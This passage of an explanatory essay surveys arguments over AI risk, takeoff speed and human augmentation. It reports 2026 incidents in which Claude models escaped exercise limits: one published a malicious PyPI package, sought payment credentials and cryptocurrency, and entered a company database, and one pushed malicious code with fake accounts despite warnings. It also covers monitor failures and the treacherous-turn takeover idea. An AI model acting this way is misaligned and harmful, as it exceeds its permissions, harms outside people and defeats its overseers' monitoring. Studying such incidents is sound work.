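In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence relevant to this step in an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public store of Python code. It needed an email address to register there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use login details for payment services and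 looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The model sought money, accounts and passwords without being told to, because they were useful for the task, much as Omohundro had predicted of the chess robot. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In some cases a model tried to stop the task. The incidents are evidence that a capable system may acquire resources without permission, but not that it will resist being switched off.

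### A small target

Unauthorised resource-gathering would matter less if the machine had roughly human values, but the fourth step in the argument is that roughly human values are not good enough. Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing one can ruin the rest. He notes that getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar. He also imagines a mind that shares almost everything people care about but lacks their dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

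A slightly wrong instruction becomes more dangerous as the machine following it becomes more powerful. Suppose a city has 100 plots of land and asks a machine to increase factory output, but forgets to mention parks. A machine that can convert only one plot a year does little harm before the council can correct the instruction. A powerful one turns every plot into factories, because any park it kept would reduce output. Bostrom's book gives a series of examples in which people try to repair a bad instruction. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins. If people forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

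In 2008 Yudkowsky was mainly thinking of goals that programmers would deliberately build into an AI. Programmers could fail philosophically, by choosing the wrong goal. A programmer who believed in communism might make it a fixed command, and the machine would go on imposing communism even after learning that it made people miserable. Programmers could also fail technically, by writing code that did not do what they thought it did. His example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then make that happiness its basic motive.

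Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence built according to Hibbard's proposal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. While it was still weak, it would be able to produce smiles only by pleasing people, so every test would go well. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to machines that learn from rewards in general, and he had already replaced the proposal with a newer one.

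A superintelligence might well know what people had meant, but Yudkowsky saw no reason it would care. The code the programmers write is the AI itself, so there is no separate AI to send the code back if it looks wrong.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, starts from a different kind of machine, modern AI, whose developers do not write its goals. They adjust a huge network of numbers until its answers score well, and they understand very little of what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are grown rather than crafted, and compare the process with natural selection. Selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but their descendants use contraception. It also gave people a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nourishing food until chemists invented calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, they argue, training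 an AI to be helpful may produce desires that go along with helpfulness during training but not afterwards.

This version of the argument makes the problem harder, because developers could choose the right goal and still not get a system that pursues it. But training has also produced systems that understand ordinary instructions far better than the machines in the older examples. A language model asked how to make people smile doesn't suggest paralysing their faces. Goertzel expected something like this in 2015, when he argued that Bostrom's examples counted against machines with simple, explicit goals. He thought an AI might absorb complex human values by interacting with people, though he admitted that it could learn the wrong lessons.

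William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, criticised the comparison with natural selection in his review of the 2025 book because developers, unlike evolution, can watch what a model does, change its training and study its internal workings. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had blurred the difference between an AI that sometimes fails to do what its developers intended and one that tries to take power from humanity. Training often produces the first kind of failure, but no one can infer from that how often it will produce the second.

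An incident in July 2026 shows how wide the gap between what an AI knows and what it cares about can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could attack computer systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. One of the models, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

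The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode without an internet connection. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the limits of the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

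Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which had that information, found no single cause and no increase in biased reasoning during training.

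They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The later Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test. Astra's result is also uncertain, because its reasoning usually described its tools' responses as fake.

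These results support the claim that a model can give the right answer about human values and still not act on it, but they do not show that the model has an alien goal of its own. Mythos 5 was trying far too hard to do what people had asked, which is a failure of the first kind in MacAskill's distinction. A more powerful system with the same fault could do great damage without trying to rule anyone, but the claim that it would permanently dominate humanity needs further argument.

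### Keeping rivals out

The fifth step is that the first superintelligence may be too far ahead for people or other machines to stop it if it is unfriendly. A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and has no rival. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because misbehaviour would lead its makers to change it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and forms a singleton.

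In the extreme case, a short lead would be enough. If the first system thinks a million times faster than people, a one-day lead gives it the equivalent of about 2,700 years of human thinking before a competitor arrives. A system that wants to protect its goals would have a strong reason to use that time to prevent a rival with different goals from emerging. Whether a lead could be worth that much depends on the speed of takeoff.

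Goertzel saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn in particular, and suggested that researchers look for the conditions that produce one in machines below human level. He also doubted that a single program would take over, and thought that many AIs, people and institutions were more likely to form a "global brain", with intelligence spread across the network.

Without this step, the case would be weaker but could still hold. Several superintelligences might hold one another in check and leave room for people, or they might compete for resources that people need. If none of them cared about humans, a balance of power among them would offer little protection. Goertzel replied that they might find somewhere else to live and ignore humanity, and that people can't predict this any better than ants can predict whether settlers will destroy their nests. The unfriendly-AI camp also compares people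 to ants, but to argue that a superintelligence could kill people without hostility, as builders kill ants when they pour concrete over a nest.

### Why a merger would not help

The augmentation camp answers that people will become the superintelligence. The unfriendly-AI camp replies that the machine part of a merged mind would not need the human part. If the machine part runs a million times faster, waiting one second for a person's decision would take more than eleven days of its own time. A machine without a human part would avoid this delay, so it would outperform the merged mind at any task where speed matters.

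According to Goertzel, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis concluded that a human-machine hybrid can either hold back its machine part to keep the human part important, and fall behind, or keep up and let the human share of its thinking shrink to almost nothing.

Merging with computers also protects people only if nobody builds a separate superintelligence. No matter how many people connect their brains to computers, one laboratory could still train a system that works without a human brain.

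Goertzel thinks de Garis has a point but concludes too much from it. Humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete, and people or hybrids may strongly influence how the first superintelligences turn out, even if they contribute little later. That influence would have to come early, and the unfriendly-AI camp says the same about alignment.

### Before the system exists

Programmers can change an AI while they are more capable than it is, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that nobody could alter a superintelligence without its consent. People would then have to live with whatever goals it already had. He thought it acceptable to succeed at both AI and Friendly AI, or to fail at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. Faster computers make that last outcome more likely because they let developers build minds without understanding them.

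In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed starting the research early. He did not support restricting supercomputers, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", and thought restrictions would have little benefit. By 2025, he and Soares wanted governments to control the large collections of chips that AI training requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can practise on weaker systems, but they say that a method must eventually work on the first try on a system that could kill everyone if the method failed. Clara Collier, reviewing their book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that this depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly carry over to the next. Max Harms of MIRI answered that even gradual progress must eventually reach a point where people can't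 undo a mistake.

Both sides can cite the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its monitors, which read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage, would have missed the worst case because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. But people found the failures, studied them and designed new tests. In Anthropic's recreation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. Developers can learn from such mistakes as long as the systems that make them are too weak to prevent it.

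Goertzel drew a different practical conclusion from the uncertainty. He thought a secret project run by governments or a small elite, an idea he found in Bostrom's book, would be more dangerous than open development by many people. He also wanted advanced AI soon enough to help protect humanity from other technologies, as Yudkowsky had in 2000. He admitted he could not prove his intuition that AGI would do more good than harm, but said nobody could prove the opposite.

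## How fast machine intelligence could pull ahead

The augmentation camp needs time, because people cannot become the greater intelligence, or keep a useful share in it, if machines far surpass them while implants and gene edits are still in trials. The unfriendly-AI camp's fear of a single dominant system also depends on speed, because a lead of a few days matters only if a great deal can happen in that time. In September 1998, people who would later take opposite sides argued on the Extropians' mailing list about how fast machine intelligence could advance, and they have never settled the question.

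### The debate of September 1998

The programmer Hal Finney remarked that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* the Singularity seems to come from people linking their minds, not from AI. Yudkowsky, who was still in his teens, replied that enhancement was great for stories because it was slow. He called it a "two-stage cycle", in which technology makes people smarter and they then have to make better technology. An AI that improves its own program has a one-step cycle. Yudkowsky had written guides to raising intelligence by brain surgery, but he thought the methods would take years and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. He added that "we will not actually be the Singularity", though a few enhanced people might write the last lines of an AI's code.

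In each round of human augmentation, someone has to have the operation, recover and learn to use the new ability before designing the next improvement, whereas a program can start running its improved version at once. But AI also needs chips, which factories have to make, so it can improve this quickly only as long as better software is enough.

In messages that Robin Hanson passed on to the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge divided the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable Singularity. He saw a high possibility that AI would lead to a hard takeoff. He thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly but become explosive once it worked, and that it could come from research nobody had thought relevant. The gentlest route was "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually grow into a single global organism. Vinge recalled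 that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries ago.

He called betting on the outcome "really foolish", then ranked the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. a very hard takeoff in a finely distributed system, made up of many small processes
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond present methods of writing software and fail to manage its complexity
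3. intelligence amplification and Metaman, tied

In 1993 Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely an easier route than pure AI. Five years later he ranked it below both a hard takeoff and outright failure. The hard takeoff he had in mind would spread through a network and would not have to start with one machine in one laboratory.

Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, tried to work out why anyone expected such speed. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors do, and he saw two problems. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years even though human brains, the processors involved, had not become faster. Computers had then become enormously faster over the twentieth century, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

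Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking to make a difference. If they came to do thousands and then millions of times as much thinking as human brains, and were as good at solving problems, the world's problem-solving ability might grow in proportion. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be a huge change, since an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

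Finney also imagined a "social shear", with ideas coming out of laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson thought this had been true throughout economic history. There had always been more ideas than people could use, he thought, and how quickly they could absorb change had long limited growth.

Vinge did not defend his views on timing in any detail, and Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which everyone sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Hanson the economist expects a rapid but knowable pace, like that of earlier revolutions. Yudkowsky includes himself as a man who loved intelligence and so "exalted the Singularity above all other things".

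### Infinity in four years

A passage in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity* was the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find. It sets out the half-serious speculation about doubling times, sometimes called the recursive Moore's law, that Yudkowsky later recalled in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. In this scenario, computers improve at the old rate until they match the human brain in about 2035, then take over the research. The first doubling of their speed after that takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

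After n doublings, the time that has passed is

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

Ten doublings make the machines about a thousand times faster and take 3.996 years. Infinitely many more doublings would have to fit into the next 34 hours.

Hanson asked what was supposed to drive the doublings. If it was the thinking of all humanity, computers should have improved correspondingly faster as the population tripled after 1930, but they had not. If it was the work of computer hardware designers, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion to their number, but he believed that their number had grown over half a century without this happening. He did not expect that hiring twice as many of them next year would halve the doubling time, or that crowds of computer researchers could have achieved much in 1700.

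The same arithmetic illustrates his objection. The series adds up to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, machines that run twice as fast still need two years for each one, and growth is merely exponential. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4½ years, and progress slows.

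Yudkowsky conceded the same day that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He wrote that the recursive Moore's law was not plausible as a scenario, because nobody could justify assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. But he also thought it was too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that think better as well as faster.

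He kept the conclusion. He thought that with as much computing power as one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he never got, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that a feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, just as people had long used paper to free their minds for new ideas. Sullivan accepted that machines would take over more of the work, but he didn't see why the process would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

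### Short cycles and shrinking gains

Cycle times matter so much because gains compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle of improvement raises ability by 20 per cent. People who improve themselves once a generation would complete one cycle in 25 years and become 1.2 times as capable. Machines that complete a cycle every six months would get through fifty in the same period and become about 9,100 times as capable (1.2 to the power of 50).

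That result assumes that the fiftieth improvement is as large as the first. The table shows what happens if the easiest improvements come first and the gains shrink.

| Gain in each machine cycle | Ability after fifty cycles, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|
| Always 20 per cent | 9,100 |
| 20 per cent at first, each gain 1 per cent smaller than the last | 1,500 |
| 20 per cent at first, each gain 10 per cent smaller than the last | 6.6 |
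| 20 per cent at first, each gain half the last | 1.5 |

In the third row, the gains shrink from 20 per cent to 18 per cent to 16.2 per cent and so on, so ability can never exceed about 6.7, however many cycles follow. After 25 years the machines are still well ahead of the people, though not godlike. Short cycles use up the easy improvements sooner, which matters a great deal if most of the possible improvements are easy ones.

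The comparison also understates how fast augmentation could work if people can improve themselves more than once in a lifetime, as Pearce's biohackers hope to do. Someone who received a better brain implant every five years, with the same 20 per cent gain each time, would be about 2.5 times as capable after 25 years. In Engelbart's kind of augmentation, which improves tools rather than brains, the cycles can be nearly as short as those of software.

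### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky also uses the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction to explain how slow, steady work could lead to a sudden change. In 1942 physicists led by Enrico Fermi built the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

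Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team held the reaction down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and on 2 December they drew out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

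Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, asked readers to imagine self-improvements in place of neutrons. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about 1,670 in all, and then the process stops. If each triggers 1.0006, the process continues, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. The physicists had added bricks at a steady pace, and the last layer looked like the others. AI developers might likewise cross the threshold with a small advance of a familiar kind.

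Crossing that threshold would not necessarily mean a hard takeoff, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. At one round a day, 1,155 rounds take more than three years, but at one a second they take 19 minutes. The reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

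Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the model to sort expectations into three.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. He imagines that the return on mental work grows only as its base-2 logarithm. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work then gets back about 9.97 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, the return rises to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of a genius would achieve little more than one copy.

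In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AIs speed up growth as they take on more of the world's mental work, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, and cites Hanson's estimate that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky argues for an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Humans have never been able to use scientific advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so human history doesn't show what a mind with that ability could do. An AI could rewrite its software and buy or steal more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

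Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would be high comes from evolution. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* did not take a tenth of the time it took to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. He admits that this version of the argument is very oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection, and engineers may find different things hard. Fermi could calculate k because he understood uranium, but Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands minds well enough to make the equivalent calculation for AI.

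### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson concentrated on whether one team could use a loop like this to overtake everybody else. The debate begins with his imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each version to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools had always helped to improve tools, but that such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

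He thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying it. As early as 1962, Engelbart understood that computers were unusually useful for improving computer tools. He also foresaw in detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for many years. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group race ahead, his laboratory should have done so. But its tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

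Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect one AI mind, or a small team of them, to do better than UberTool.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with tools.

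If tools make half of a team's work ten times faster, the team works only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long. Even infinitely fast tools could only double its speed. Engelbart's tools helped people to write, find and share things, but people still had to do the thinking with the same brains. A machine that could also do the thinking would remove this limit, provided nothing else in the work remained slow.

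Engelbart's laboratory is a limited test, because it is a single case that ended when the money ran out. But its funding troubles are still some evidence against a rapid lead, since a team with radically better tools should have been able to show results that sponsors wanted. Later events have also supported Hanson's point about small insights. The leading AI systems come from large organisations that draw on a huge shared literature and compete closely with one another, not from a few people with a secret design.

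Hanson also listed conditions that let the winner of a technological race get far ahead. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks of information and shared standards narrow it. The form of life on Earth today seems to have eliminated every trace of any others. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson thought was mainly because other people could learn about them more easily.

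These forecasts give little reason to hope that unaided human brains will keep up. If the economy doubled every year, as in the slower part of Hanson's range, it would grow more than 33-million-fold in a 25-year human generation. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one machine would pull far ahead of the others.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They divide the "one-step" cycle into three ways AI could help produce better AI, and estimate the chance that each loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating once AI does all the work.

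| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce enough chips | About 65 per cent |
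| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 80 per cent |

They expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip researchers often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves less for a machine to learn from. Factories come last because they need advanced robots. They put the chance that software and chip technology together produce acceleration at about 75 per cent. Adding factories raises it to about 90 per cent. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

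Whether progress accelerates depends on the return on extra research, which Hanson had asked about in 1998. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the quality of AI software, the improved AIs complete the next doubling faster than the last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software quality for each doubling of mental work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The following table shows what those numbers would mean if AIs did all the research, worked at a speed proportional to the quality of their software, had a fixed supply of chips, and took one year to complete the first doubling.

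| Doublings of quality per doubling of research | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 18,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 39 per cent shorter | 2.5 years |

A thousandfold improvement could therefore take less than three years or longer than recorded history, and the evidence does not exclude either. The central estimate favours acceleration, but only slightly. With any value above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the recursive Moore's law, so in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years at 1.2, or about two and a half years at 3.6. In practice, the time needed to train each new model would keep the doublings from getting shorter indefinitely.

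Even accelerating progress would eventually stop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone could improve by about 13 powers of ten before it reached physical limits, which they compare to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to GPT-3 a year later. Better chip technology could add two such jumps, and more chips could add another two to five.

They also expect the type of explosion to influence who gains power. If software improvements alone were enough to cause an explosion, it would probably happen first in the United States, and the owners of the best algorithms and the most chips would gain most of the power. An explosion that required new factories would involve more countries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states, and would give rivals more time to respond. A software-only explosion would therefore make Bostrom's singleton more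 likely.

### AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work in the software loop, though people were still part of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The company also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

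In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. On this scale, AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, it "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that AI collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. But Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any area, which would mean finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without a person.

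All this work has had a smaller effect on the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The limit on Engelbart's tools applies here too. If coding takes half of a laboratory's time and AI does all of it instantly, the laboratory works only twice as fast.

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in October and found no significant one. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest model, drew on measurements and a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's working code, yet about 88 per cent of changes needed human input. The share that people handed entirely to an agent rose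 from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Since 1 April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

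In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke of getting onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the industry was "pretty far from the end state", though agents and researchers already worked together on new models. He also described a bottleneck in computing, since the computers available in 2026 reflected decisions he had made in 2024, and every company wished it had planned for twice as many. In the same month, most of the researchers interviewed for a report by Gladstone AI expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

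At the end of November DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster releases and better performance of the Gemini 4 models to advances in self-improvement, but he gave no measurement of their effect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no big, sudden change. His account does not necessarily contradict the October report. He was speaking of four models, including Neon, which Google released after the report on Argon. AI may well have helped improve all four, but not yet enough to distinguish its effect from that of more money and chips.

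*TasteVal*, a study published in October 2026, tests AI models on one of the jobs that DeepMind said people still had to do. It measures "experimental taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts, measured by the computing power needed to make the same progress. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025.

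This matters because of Pichai's bottleneck. If laboratories are short of computers for experiments, a researcher who needs fewer experiments eases the shortage, while thousands of extra AI programmers may only add to the demand. The study puts its results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's estimate of the chance that better experimental taste alone would produce runaway progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

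The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble research at the leading companies. The designers chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which probably favored the models. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and might have done even better with an equal budget.

### Which observations favour which camp

People who expect a gradual transformation can point out that AI now writes most of the code at two leading companies without any visible intelligence explosion. Its help arrived in stages, and each company's staff adapted along the way. Several companies have stayed close together, much as Hanson's argument about leaking information would suggest. Their researchers are also augmented in Engelbart's sense, since a researcher with a team of agents can achieve more than one working alone.

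The unfriendly-AI camp can answer that the reaction in Fermi's pile levelled off after every pull of the rod except the last, so steady progress while people are still involved is a poor guide to what will happen without them. This is fair, but the same reply would fit almost any record short of an explosion, so it is not evidence that k will pass 1. A better test would be whether improvements accelerate once AI does nearly all the research, with no increase in computing power. DeepMind's attempt to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra chips is a start, but people still took part in most of the work it measured.

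Yudkowsky's original contrast between the two cycles favors the unfriendly-AI camp. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and this didn't require anyone to become more intelligent. If the trend continues, human researchers will do a smaller share of the work even as humans and machines achieve more together. A soft takeoff would give people years to adapt their laws and institutions, but it would help them stay more intelligent than machines only if they could improve themselves at roughly the same pace.

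## What human augmentation has achieved

AI has improved far faster than human brains. Implants now let some paralysed people talk and use a computer, and clinics sell an embryo test that may slightly raise a child's expected intelligence. Working with AI has helped many more healthy adults, though most of the improvement has been in the AI.

### Brain implants

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, implanted its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The implant's roughly 1,000 electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms, and software turns the signals into cursor movements. Participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they think only about where the cursor should go.

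Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. Someone who correctly picked one of 1,024 (2^10) equally likely targets every second would score 10. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants have reached that range and that one, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. All these figures come from Neuralink, and no health authority has approved its implant.

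A team at the University of California, Davis, has published much fuller results. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles, which had paralysed him and badly slurred his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speaking. When he tries to speak, software estimates the sounds he intends and turns them into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job.

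He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right at the first attempt and corrected another 13 per cent. When the researchers gave him sentences to repeat aloud, the software got more than 99 per cent of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. He later found mouthing words silently less tiring. In the same test, this raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but lowered accuracy to 96.5 per cent.

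*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes another implant, which let two paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers. They reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, since the earlier letters make most of the later ones easy to guess. By that estimate, 56 words a minute, at five letters a word, is about 5 bits per second.

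| Interface | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | About 2 |
| Davis implant, cursor | – | 2.9 |
| Davis implant, speech | 56 | About 5 |
| Mouse, used by able-bodied people | – | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink, best reported cursor speed | – | More than 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 140 | About 12 |
| Vinge's 1993 yardstick for stroke patients | – | 100 |
| Vinge's 1993 yardstick for the optic nerve | – | 1,000,000 |

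The cursor and speech figures were calculated differently, so small differences between them mean little. Both are far below the figures Vinge set, and nobody has come close to his million bits per second. Still, about a twentieth of his figure for stroke patients was enough for a paralysed man to keep his job.

Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, reports more than 200 bits per second for its device. It obtained that figure in sheep, according to the technology site Live in the Future. The figure measures how fast the device can collect information from a brain, not how fast a person can communicate. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words through the device and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

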